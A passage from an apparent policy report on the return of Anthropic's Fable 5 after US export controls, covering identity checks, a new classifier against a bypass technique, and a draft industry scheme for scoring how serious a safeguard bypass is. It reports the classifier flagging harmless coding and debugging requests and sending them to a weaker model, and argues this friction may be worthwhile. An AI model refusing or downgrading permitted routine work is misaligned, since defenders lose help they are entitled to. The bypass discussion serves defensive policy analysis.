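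The episode also shows an unexpected benefit of identity checks. If Anthropic had already verified its approved users' nationality, it might have kept some American defenders connected. Employers would have had to confirm which staff were foreign nationals, and Anthropic would still have had to cut off defenders abroad. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, so it was willing to treat some users differently once it knew who they were.

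The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

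Anthropic acknowledged that Fable's new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos. The second objection has weakened since Anthropic opened applications for Mythos models in October.

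If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier prevents very little harm, because attackers can do the same thing with weaker models. As a safeguard against attackers, it probably creates more friction for defenders than its protection justifies. But Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government on Fable's return, and for most defenders a more restricted Fable was better than none. A developer may therefore have good reason to add a requirement that stops hardly any attackers if a government would otherwise shut down the model.

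To make that less likely, Anthropic is drafting a common way to score how serious a bypass is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed criteria are how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if the eight other models really can do the same work.
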